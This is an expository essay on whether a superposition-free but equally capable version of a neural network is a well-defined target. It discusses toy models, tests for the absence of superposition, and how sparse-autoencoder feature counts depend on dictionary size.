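# Whether "the same model without superposition" is a well-defined target

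## What the target is and where it came from

Neural networks appear to store information in superposition, which means they represent more properties of their input than they have dimensions, by letting the directions that stand for those properties overlap. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internals. Superposition is mostly a nuisance for this work, because where directions overlap, no single part of the network stands for a single thing. Some researchers in the field have therefore hoped to build a model that does everything an ordinary model does without the overlap, but it is not obvious that this describes one definite model.

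### Features as directions

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list of numbers, called its activations. The length of the output list is the layer's width, written $m$. Many layers apply a simple function to each number separately, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers call the positions in such a list neurons. Other parts of a network have no such function. The main example is the residual stream of a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), which is a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Individual positions have no special role in the residual stream, and only directions matter.

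A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, for instance that a passage is in French or that it mentions a dog. What exactly counts as one is part of the dispute. The usual working assumption is that each feature $i$ has its own direction $w_i$ in the $m$-dimensional space of activations, and that the activation vector $h$ is a weighted sum of these directions:

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots$$

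Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the given input. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, which assign each word a vector. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and list a fair number of counterexamples.

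If the directions are perpendicular and have length one, reading a feature is easy because the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$ is exactly $f_i$. An $m$-dimensional space has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $m$. Using those extra directions causes interference, which is the error in reading one feature caused by other active features whose directions overlap with it. Interference arises only when overlapping features are active on the same input, so the extra directions are worth using when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the paper from Harvard and the AI company Anthropic that introduced the target, gives the example of a feature for Martin Luther King, to whom very few words of ordinary text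 refer.

"Toy Models of Superposition" opens with an experiment in which a network has to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When every feature is always active, the network learns to give the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network keeps four, arranged in two pairs, and the two features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, and they point to the corners of a pentagon.

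In a regular pentagon, neighboring arrows have a dot product of about 0.31 and non-neighboring arrows have one of about −0.81. If a single feature is active at strength 1, its own arrow gives a reading of 1, its two neighbors falsely read 0.31, and the other two read −0.81. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU also removes the false positives, but lowers the true reading to 0.69. The plane can therefore hold five features as long as only one is active at a time. If two non-neighbors are both active at strength 1, their arrows add up to a short arrow that points at the inactive feature between them. That feature reads 0.62, while the two active ones read 0.19 each. No method of reading the activations can fix this, because the middle feature alone, at strength 0.62, would have produced the same activations.

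### Polysemantic neurons

Researchers came to the idea of superposition while trying to explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated properties. One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to a single property is called monosemantic. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because a layer that represents more features than it has neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each feature.

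Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, however. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest example. If two features sit on two neurons, one each, and the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. The two feature directions are still perpendicular, so each feature can be read without interference from the other. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence of superposition, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

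### The imagined larger model

Elhage and colleagues also proposed that the networks people train are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". In the larger network, every feature would have its own neuron and nothing would interfere. The real network would be a compressed copy of it, with errors. The idea of "the same model without superposition" comes from this proposal, which has since become a common picture in the field. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes polysemantic networks as compressed versions of hypothetical larger ones.

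The toy experiments build the supposition into their design. The input is a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers, which the paper treats as the activations of the imagined larger model, one neuron per feature. The small network compresses it to $m$ numbers and tries to restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, and training minimizes the squared error on each feature, weighted by its importance. Superposition, where the network represents more features than it has dimensions, appears once the features are sparse enough, but only if the network has the ReLU.

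Storing features in superposition is not enough to justify saying that a network simulates a larger one, so *Toy Models of Superposition* also tests computation. It trains small networks to output the absolute value of each feature. A network with enough neurons can use two per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values, and a network with six neurons and three features learned this solution. In a network with 40 neurons and 100 features, each neuron served one feature when inputs were dense, but every neuron became highly polysemantic when inputs were very sparse, and the network still computed useful approximations. In this case we can specify the larger model, which would have 200 neurons, two for each feature, and no interference.

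One can say what a toy model would be without superposition because the experimenters made up its features. Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model. After considering several definitions, "Toy Models of Superposition" uses a working definition of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. It acknowledges that this is slightly circular. The circularity matters for the target because the larger model is defined as the one that gives each feature a neuron, and the features are defined as whatever the larger model gives neurons to.

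### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues define a "solution to superposition" as any method that lets someone list all of a model's features. They describe three approaches: training a model without superposition, finding the overlapping feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combining the two by training a model that has less superposition or whose features are easier to find. They consider the first two roughly equivalent, because someone who knew all the feature directions could, with high probability, unfold the ordinary model's activations into those of a larger model without superposition.

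Decomposing a model after training doesn't affect its performance, but one problem is that somebody has to decide how many features to look for. In a model with one neuron per feature, you could find that number by counting the neurons.

The standard tool on this route is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that researchers train on recorded activations of the model under study. It rewrites each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

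$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i\, d_i, \qquad z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + c_i)$$

Each of the $F$ entries is a latent, a candidate for a feature of the model. The vector $d_i$ is its direction, and $z_i$ is its strength on the current input, which the SAE computes from $h$ with learned weights $e_i$ and a learned offset $c_i$. The researcher picks the dictionary size $F$ before training, and the features that come out depend on that choice. Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

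$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} z_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, increases in proportion to the strength of each active latent, so it favors descriptions that use few latents. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$ is included because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. Barez and colleagues report that this version now serves mainly as a baseline. Newer versions limit the number of active latents in other ways, for example by keeping only the $k$ strongest.

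*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On a typical token (a word or piece of a word), fewer than 300 latents were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. This was probably as close as anyone had come by then to seeing the imagined larger network behind a commercial model, though up to 35% of the variance remained unexplained.

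### The price of removing superposition

The first route, training without superposition, was easy in the toy models. Elhage and colleagues added an L1 penalty on the network's hidden activations, $\lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$, which eliminated superposition but raised the loss. Unlike the SAE's penalty, which acts on a description of the model, this one changes the model itself. They interpret this result as the penalty removing features below some threshold of importance. If so, the penalized network has the same number of neurons but fewer features, so it is not the imagined larger model, which has more neurons and keeps every feature. Although both lack superposition, only the larger model has a good claim to be "the same" model.

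Elhage and colleagues expected that removing superposition would greatly increase the loss in language models, where many features are very rare. For example, language models know of people with a modest public presence, including several of these researchers, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. Features that rare pack very densely. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) later supported this expectation, finding that among toy models of equal dimension, those with stronger superposition had lower loss. But Elhage and colleagues argue in a footnote that a small reduction in superposition should barely increase the loss, because training settles on an amount at which a slight change in either direction makes no difference. All these estimates assume a fixed number of neurons, and they might be different for a fixed amount of computation.

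*Toy Models of Superposition* treats the sharp transitions it found as encouraging. In its experiment, two features compete for a single dimension, while the sparsity of both and the importance of the second are varied. The second feature is ignored, gets the dimension to itself, or shares it with the first, with the two pointing in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes looked abrupt, like the boundary between ice and water. If superposition had only faded gradually as conditions changed, it might have kept shrinking without ever vanishing. Separate phases suggest that there is a regime with no superposition, and the problem becomes pushing a model into it.

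Comments that Elhage and colleagues published alongside the paper qualify this. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the offset $b$, and found that in one of the transitions the best weights change continuously with sparsity. For that transition, someone has to decide how small an overlap counts as none. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. That makes the toy result less general, but it also means that a designer can influence where the boundaries fall.

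A year later the Anthropic group had changed its mind about training without superposition. Bricken and colleagues report that they made activations as sparse as possible, with only one neuron active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they consider a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If it fires for the first two, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Training for accurate prediction therefore favors a neuron that responds to two features, and Bricken and colleagues judged the approach "fundamentally non-viable" for language models.

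The example requires more features than neurons, since with four neurons each feature could have its own at no loss. It is a stronger objection to a superposition-free model of ordinary width than to the imagined larger one. It also shows that the group had wanted readable neurons all along, which the absence of superposition does not guarantee. Work on training more interpretable models has continued regardless, and Barez and colleagues cover it in part of their survey.

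### Why anyone wants it

The main reason is safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive its users, and testing its behavior cannot cover every situation. If one could list all the features, one could make statements about all of them, and in a model with one neuron per feature, that list is the list of neurons. A useful statement might be that no feature for deception takes part in certain computations. It would probably not be that the model has no such feature, because a model of the world has to represent deceit.

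The other reason is scientific. Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model, so nobody can check whether an SAE has found them. A superposition-free model might supply that ground truth, and the paper describes it as worth having for this purpose even if it performed badly.

A model used in a safety argument about a deployed system must perform well enough to deploy, but its internals need not resemble those of any existing model. A model used as ground truth can perform poorly, but it must have the same features as the ordinary model, or comparing the two will reveal little about the ordinary model.

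### What the phrase leaves open

Anyone who uses the phrase "the same model without superposition, equally capable" has at least five choices to make before it specifies a model. The discussion below covers those choices, then the models built so far, and then a benchmark that might settle the matter.

1. What test shows that superposition is absent? The rotated pair of features rules out judging by the look of the neurons. A test on directions has to say how much overlap it allows, and a test on readings has to say who does the reading and how accurately.
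2. Which features are on the list? The penalized toy network passes easily if the list contains only the features it kept. For a language model the list usually comes from a tool such as an SAE, with a dictionary size that somebody chose.
3. What form may a feature take? The pentagon gives each feature one arrow. Some features, such as the days of the week laid out on a circle, need a plane, and then counting features against dimensions is no longer straightforward.
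4. What makes the new model the same as the old one? It could give the same answers, represent the same features or carry out the same computation. The 200-neuron network for absolute values shares its task with the 40-neuron one, but it does not make the same errors.
5. What does "equally capable" hold equal? Two models are loss-matched if they predict text equally well on average, and that says nothing about their width or about what they cost to run. With width held equal, the toy results suggest that the model without superposition will usually do worse.

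## Deciding how to test that superposition is absent

Anyone who claims a model has no superposition needs a test that the model could have failed. Several tests are in use, and they give different results even for arrangements of two features, so whether a model passes can depend on which test its builders pick. We can separate this problem from the others by assuming for now that the model's features and their directions are known.

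### Looking at the neurons

Superposition is only one possible explanation of polysemanticity, which researchers observe when a neuron responds to several properties. Checking that each neuron responds to a single property is therefore a test for polysemanticity rather than for superposition itself.

In the pair of perpendicular features rotated by 45 degrees, for instance, the first neuron's activation is $0.71(f_1 - f_2)$ and the second's is $0.71(f_1 + f_2)$, but the features don't interfere. This would be unremarkable in the residual stream. It is harder to get in the output of a ReLU layer, because the second feature on its own would have to make the first neuron negative. Unless a constant offset keeps the activations positive, features that sometimes occur alone must have directions without negative entries in that layer, and two such directions are perpendicular only if they share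 no neurons. A shared neuron in a ReLU layer is therefore better evidence of overlap than the rotation example suggests.

Sometimes a neuron responds to a mixture of features because the computation requires it. A network can multiply two numbers using the identity $xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2$, with neurons that respond to the sum and the difference. A researcher who varies $x$ and $y$ separately will find that every neuron responds to both, even though the problem has only two dimensions and nothing needs compressing.

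Chance can also produce polysemantic neurons, even when a model has enough neurons to give each feature its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied toy models with at least as many neurons $m$ as features $n$, and a penalty that pushed each feature onto a single neuron. At random initialization, any two features have a chance of $1/m$ of being strongest on the same neuron. In half of those cases they have opposite signs there, so the ReLU at the output can keep them apart and training does not separate them. This predicts about $n^2/4m$ shared neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons in a model with 256 neurons and 4 in a model with 4,096. The experiments fit the prediction over this range. However, no two features occurred together in the training data, so sharing a neuron did not increase the loss, and it is unclear how often the same thing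 happens in language models.

Neurons can also look polysemantic when they are not. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that activate a neuron may share a word form, which confounds measurements based on neurons. A neuron that activates on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may just be responding to the word.

If each neuron in a layer responded to only one feature on the list, the feature directions would have no neurons in common and would have to be perpendicular. But it is hard to establish that each neuron responds to only one feature, even when all the neurons look clean. Elhage and colleagues found that many neurons in their toy networks had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for some secondary features, so the strongest activations of such a neuron would nearly all come from the primary feature. According to Shi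 and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that the top examples for random directions show coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. Clean neurons also don't establish that a layer has at least as many neurons as features. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) made the neurons of a toy model more monosemantic without increasing the loss, even when the model had fewer neurons than features.

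### Counting features against dimensions

The simplest test on directions compares the number of features $n$ with the width $m$. If $n$ is larger, some directions must overlap, and one can calculate by how much. For directions of length one, Shi and colleagues give the bound

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{n(n-m)}{m}.$$

For five features in two dimensions, the minimum total is 7.5, or 1.5 per feature, and the regular pentagon attains it. Elhage and colleagues use this per-feature sum to measure directly how much a feature shares its dimension. The sum is 0 when the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others. When it is 1 or more, some group of other features can produce as strong a reading for the feature as the feature itself does.

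Features can overlap even when a layer has far fewer features than dimensions. In a layer with a thousand dimensions, three features could still point to the corners of a triangle in a single plane. Elhage and colleagues give a stricter test, under which a representation has no superposition if the matrix $W^{\top}W$ is invertible, meaning that no feature direction is a weighted sum of the others. The triangle fails because its three directions add up to zero. But a feature that the model ignores has a column of zeros in $W$, and one such column makes $W^{\top}W$ non-invertible. The toy network that keeps two of five features would therefore also fail, even though its features don't overlap, unless someone first removes the three dropped features from the list.

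Two features at 60 degrees in a plane pass both of these tests, even though their directions overlap. If the directions are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), the dot product of the activations with the first direction is $f_1 + 0.5 f_2$, where the second term is interference. But the dot product with (1, −0.58) is just $f_1$, so anyone who knows both directions can avoid the interference. In the residual stream, one could also make the two directions perpendicular by changing coordinates and undoing the change in the weights that follow. Ignoring normalization steps, the model would behave exactly as before. It seems odd to say that this removes superposition, which is a reason to prefer the invertibility test to one that requires right angles.

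Another weakness of counting is that a plane contains infinitely many directions. A thousand directions in two dimensions do not represent a thousand features if nothing could ever read most of them.

### Overlap plus recoverability

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, add this missing condition. They define a set of features as being in superposition if it meets two conditions:

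1. Interference: the direction of each feature has a nonzero dot product with that of at least one other feature in the set.
2. Recoverability: a single decoder, meaning a function that takes in the activations and outputs estimates of the features, reads every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance $\varepsilon$.

The measure of accuracy is the share of a feature's variance that the decoder $\psi$ explains,

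$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f_i - \psi(h)_i)^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)},$$

and recoverability requires $R_i^2 \geq 1 - \varepsilon$. A perfect reading scores 1, and always guessing the feature's average scores 0. The overlap need not do any harm, and Prieto and colleagues find that it can even help when features are correlated.

The definition allows any decoder, but one can restrict it to a decoder class, meaning a particular kind of function for reading features back. Shi and colleagues distinguish four classes. Linear decoders take weighted sums of the activations and add constants. Decoders in the second class also apply a fixed simple function, such as a ReLU, to each sum, as a standard SAE does to compute its latents. Sparse-optimization decoders search, separately for each input, for a small set of active features that would account for the activations. The fourth class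 includes any function.

Shi and colleagues also introduce two measures. The packing degree is the size of the largest set of features that meets both conditions, divided by the width:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{m} \max |F|.$$

A packing degree above 1 means the layer has more readable features than dimensions. The superposition benefit measures whether the overlap reduces error. It is the smallest total squared error possible with perpendicular directions at the same width, minus the smallest possible with the actual directions. Both measures depend on the decoder class and on how often the features occur, and the packing degree also depends on the tolerance.

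The packing degree can be below 1 even in a layer with more features than dimensions. Suppose a layer has three dimensions, two features share one of them, and two other features have a dimension each. All four may be readable, but the packing degree counts only the two that overlap, so it is 2/3. A builder who wants to show that superposition is absent therefore has to aim for a packing degree of 0.

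### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example in the survey shows how much depends on the decoder. It has two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The layer has one dimension, and the features point in opposite directions along it, so the activation is $h = f_1 - f_2$.

A ReLU decoder reads the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This is exactly right when neither feature is active and when only one is. When both are active, they cancel out and the decoder misses both. That happens with probability $p^2$, and the variance of each feature is $p(1-p)$, so

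$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If each feature is active 5% of the time, $R^2$ is about 0.95, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder has an $R^2$ of only 0.5 however rare the features are, because each feature contributes half of the variance of $h$ and no weighted sum can separate the two contributions.

With a tolerance of 0.1, the two features are therefore in superposition with a packing degree of 2 if ReLU decoders are allowed, but the packing degree is 0 if only linear decoders are allowed. The benefit also depends on which decoders are allowed. In the best perpendicular arrangement, the dimension represents one feature and the other is estimated by its average, with a squared error of 0.0475. Pointing the features in opposite directions reduces the error to about 0.005 if any decoder is allowed, but with linear decoders the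 error stays at 0.0475 and the benefit is zero.

The following table gives the verdicts on four small arrangements. "Passes" means the test finds no superposition. The rare features are those of the example, the tolerance is 0.1, and the last row assumes that the list omits the three dropped features.

| Arrangement | One feature per neuron | No more features than dimensions | Overlap plus recoverability, linear decoder | Overlap plus recoverability, ReLU decoder |
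|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular features, rotated by 45 degrees | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Two features at 60 degrees in two dimensions | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Two rare features, opposite in one dimension | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Two of five features kept, one neuron each | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The row for the rare features shows that, oddly, a test for absence based on this definition becomes easier to pass when the decoder is weaker or the tolerance is tighter. At a tolerance of 0.05 instead of 0.1, even the ReLU decoder narrowly misses the tolerance, so the same two features no longer count as being in superposition. A test meant to catch superposition should therefore use a capable decoder and a fairly loose tolerance, even though a builder who wants to pass would choose a weak decoder and a tight tolerance.

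### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One set of overlapping features and one decoder that reads them well enough are sufficient to show that superposition is present, but showing that it is absent requires ruling out every such set and every permitted decoder. This requires an upper bound on what the decoders could achieve, which a failed search does not provide. For example, someone who trained only linear decoders on the two rare features would not get past a score of 0.5 and might conclude that the layer had half lost them, even though adding a ReLU raises the score to 0.95.

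In this example we can work out the bound. No decoder can have a lower squared error than one that outputs the average value of $f_1$ for each value of $h$. Only $h = 0$ leaves any doubt, since it can mean that both features are active or that neither is. The resulting maximum is

$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{p^2 + (1-p)^2},$$

which is 0.9475 at $p = 0.05$, hardly above the ReLU decoder's 0.9474. So at a tolerance of 0.05, no decoder of any kind will do. But the calculation uses the exact probability of every combination of features, and nobody knows those probabilities for a language model.

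Linear decoders are easier to rule out, because ordinary regression finds the best one when given the true feature values on enough data. If that decoder scores low, no other linear decoder can do better. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that if one linear map has to read every feature accurately on every allowed input, the width must grow almost as fast as the square of the number of features active at once. This holds for any choice of directions and linear map. Decoders that use sparse optimization need a width that grows only in proportion to the number of active features, apart from logarithmic factors.

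These guarantees cover the worst possible input, which a model may never receive. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that linear decoding of a typical input needs far fewer dimensions, in proportion to $k \log n$ for $k$ active features out of $n$. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) treats features as either on or off and studies when a ReLU decoder identifies exactly which ones are on. If the feature directions are well spread in $m$ dimensions, the decoder succeeds on nearly all random inputs with up to about $m/\log n$ active features, but the paper's guarantees for every possible input stop at about $\sqrt{m}$. For a million features in 10,000 dimensions, these limits are roughly 700 and 100 active features, ignoring constants. A test therefore has to specify the inputs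 as well as the decoder and the tolerance.

Another way to bound all decoders at once is to find two inputs with different features and identical activations. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example in which red, green and blue are three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red with one third of full red and no green or blue lands on the same point as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, so no decoder can tell them apart. But if every color that occurs uses at most two of the three, each point in the plane stands for only one color.

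All of these bounds would establish absence by showing that overlapping features are unreadable. Under the two-part definition, a model that muddled its features beyond recovery would therefore count as free of superposition, though nobody wants to build such a model. It makes more sense to require that every listed feature be readable and that its direction overlap with the others by no more than a stated amount. This is a positive claim, which one good decoder and a table of dot products can establish. The builder must still establish a universal claim, but now it is that no features are missing from the list, because once $m$ perpendicular features fill a layer of width $m$, any further feature must overlap with at least one of them.

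### Which decoders to allow

A good argument for linear decoders is that each layer of a network starts with a linear map, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly readable feature in one step. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah considers making "almost linearly readable" part of the definition of a linear representation, though he is not very confident that it belongs there. But the next layer usually applies a nonlinear function too, so a test with only linear decoders could miss features that the next layer can separate.

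Allowing every possible decoder creates the opposite problem, because the test then finds too much. If a layer retains the whole text in some form, an unlimited decoder can compute any property of the text from it, whether or not the model ever did. Even a linear decoder can find too much. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Hänni and colleagues that, for suitable random one-layer networks, a linear map can read whether both features in any given pair of input features are active. Those networks have learned nothing, so a successful reading doesn't show that a model uses the feature.

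A linear map followed by a ReLU seems the best default for a claim about a single layer, since it roughly matches what the next layer can compute. A safety argument might need a stronger class, because the remaining layers together can compute more than the next one alone.

### Where to test

A transformer can pass a test for the absence of superposition in one place and fail it in another. Each layer has a block of neurons called an MLP, which adds its output to the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that one MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the stream has received the output of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

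If a designer made each of those neurons monosemantic for a different feature, every MLP would pass a test on its neurons. But the stream between the MLPs might have to carry $100m$ features in $m$ dimensions. By the bound on overlaps, the squared dot products of a feature with all the others would then add up to at least 99 on average. The actual number of features in the stream is probably lower, because several neurons can represent the same feature, and the 2021 paper reports hints that some neurons delete what earlier layers wrote.

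Making the whole model wider wouldn't help, because the ratio of neurons to dimensions would stay the same. To give every MLP neuron in the first 25 layers its own dimension, the residual stream would have to be 25 times as wide as an MLP, but in current designs it is a quarter as wide. In practice, "superposition-free" therefore probably means free of superposition at the neurons. That may be enough for listing a model's features neuron by neuron. It is less useful for tracing how features in one layer produce features in another, because those connections run through the stream, where superposition causes interference. A test on the stream has to use directions rather than individual dimensions.

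### Cheap ways to pass

A model can pass all the tests described so far by representing fewer features. The L1 penalty made the toy models do this, but a network can also do so without a penalty. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. With the usual squared error, it learned half the features and dropped the rest. When the errors were raised to the fourth power instead, it learned all 100 about equally well, with shared neurons. Under squared error, the standard deviation of the per-feature errors was 0.999 times their average, almost exactly the ratio expected if half the features have no error and the other half have the same large one. With the fourth power and the other higher exponents they tried, the ratio was below 0.05.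 A benchmark could catch dropped features by reporting accuracy for each feature, provided that its list of features comes from somewhere other than the model being tested.

A builder can also leave features off the list, quite possibly without knowing it. Olah notes that an SAE with 13 million features found some for San Francisco neighborhoods, but Claude also stores information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He estimates that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found, and suspects the rarest may be effectively impossible to find. Rare features also cause the least interference when stored in superposition, so they are the most likely to overlap as well as the most likely to be missing from the list.

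The easiest way to pass is to declare the neurons to be the features. A layer with $m$ neurons then has $m$ features with perpendicular directions, each readable without error, so every network passes. Even the pentagon passes if the plane's horizontal and vertical coordinates are taken as its only two features. These account for the activations completely, so checking how much variance the features explain would not reveal the problem. Elhage and colleagues remark that "cat" and "car" seem to be features while "cat + car" and "cat − car" seem to be mixtures of features. Most people would agree, but a 45-degree rotation turns one pair into the other, so tests of overlap and readability cannot be used to decide which pair is right. Deciding would require independent reasons to think that the model has one correct list of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose a theory on which it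 does in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*.

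## Listing the model's features: dictionary size, splitting and absorption

Every test in the previous section needs a list of features. For a language model, researchers have to find those features, and the number of features determines how wide a layer without superposition would have to be. So far, the number found has depended heavily on the search method.

### Three definitions of a feature

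Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions of a feature. The first counts any function of the input. This gives far too many features, because every mixture of two features is also a function of the input. The second counts only properties that people can understand. That would leave out properties for which nobody has a concept yet, such as a chemical structure that AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system, might have discovered before any chemist did. The third, which they prefer although it is slightly circular, counts any property that would get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network.

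The third definition works well for properties that already have neurons. Curve detectors appear in image classifiers of many sizes above some minimum, so curves are a feature. Elhage and colleagues admit in a footnote that the definition is unhelpful for features in superposition, which are the features a superposition-free model would have to separate. Checking whether a property qualifies would require training larger and larger models until one had a neuron for it.

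Even someone with unlimited computing power might never reach a final list of features. Elhage and colleagues expect any given feature to get its own neuron eventually as models grow, provided that features differ in importance. They also expect that arbitrarily large models can keep a large fraction of their features in superposition. Both can be true if larger models also represent more features. Each feature would then get its own neuron at some model size, but no single model would give all features their own neurons. If the list of features were finite, the largest size that any feature on it requires would be enough for all of them. However, they often imagine infinitely many features whose importance shrinks toward zero, and they suggest that a language model might benefit from representing every person ever mentioned in writing.

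A narrower approach is to list only the features that one particular ordinary model represents. That list is presumably finite, and it is the one needed to build "the same" model. But researchers then have to extract it from the ordinary model, which in practice has mostly meant training a sparse autoencoder.

### How the count depends on dictionary size

The most systematic evidence on dictionary size comes from Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained eight SAEs on activations from one place in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with a residual stream of width 768. Each dictionary was twice as large as the one before. The last column of the table gives the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, where setting the activations to zero counts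 as losing all of it.

| Latents | Latents per dimension | Active latents per token | Reconstruction error | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 1,536 | 2 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 94.2% |
| 3,072 | 4 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 6,144 | 8 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 12,288 | 16 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 24,576 | 32 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 49,152 | 64 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
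| 98,304 | 128 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

If we count each latent as a feature, the SAE with 3,072 latents implies 4 features per dimension and the one with 49,152 implies 64. The superposition-free equivalent of this layer is then sixteen times as wide in the second case, although the activations are the same and the two SAEs preserve performance to within about two percentage points of each other. The table shows no natural stopping point, since the last doubling of dictionary size still reduced the error by 6%.

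The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet show a similar pattern at a larger scale. Templeton and colleagues classed a latent as dead if it was never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, leaving roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live ones. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents. I think this is weak evidence that the features were running out, because Templeton and colleagues expect better training to reduce the number of dead latents, and a latent for something very rare could look dead on a sample of this size.

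### What the extra latents are

Larger dictionaries add features that smaller ones missed, but they also replace old latents with narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, three latents took its place: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. If larger dictionaries only added missing features, we could treat the feature count as unfinished rather than arbitrary.

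Leask and colleagues separated the two effects with a method they call stitching. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. The result depended mostly on each latent's cosine similarity to the directions in the smaller SAE, which is the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length one. Latents whose similarity to every direction was below 0.7 usually reduced the error, so they carried new information. The others usually increased the error because the stitched SAE then represented the same thing twice. They helped only when they replaced their counterparts in the smaller SAE.

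The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 that were new by this measure compared with the SAE with 768, and adding them all to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One was for the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete. As a control, Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size and found matches for 94% of the latents, so random variation in training explains little of the difference between sizes.

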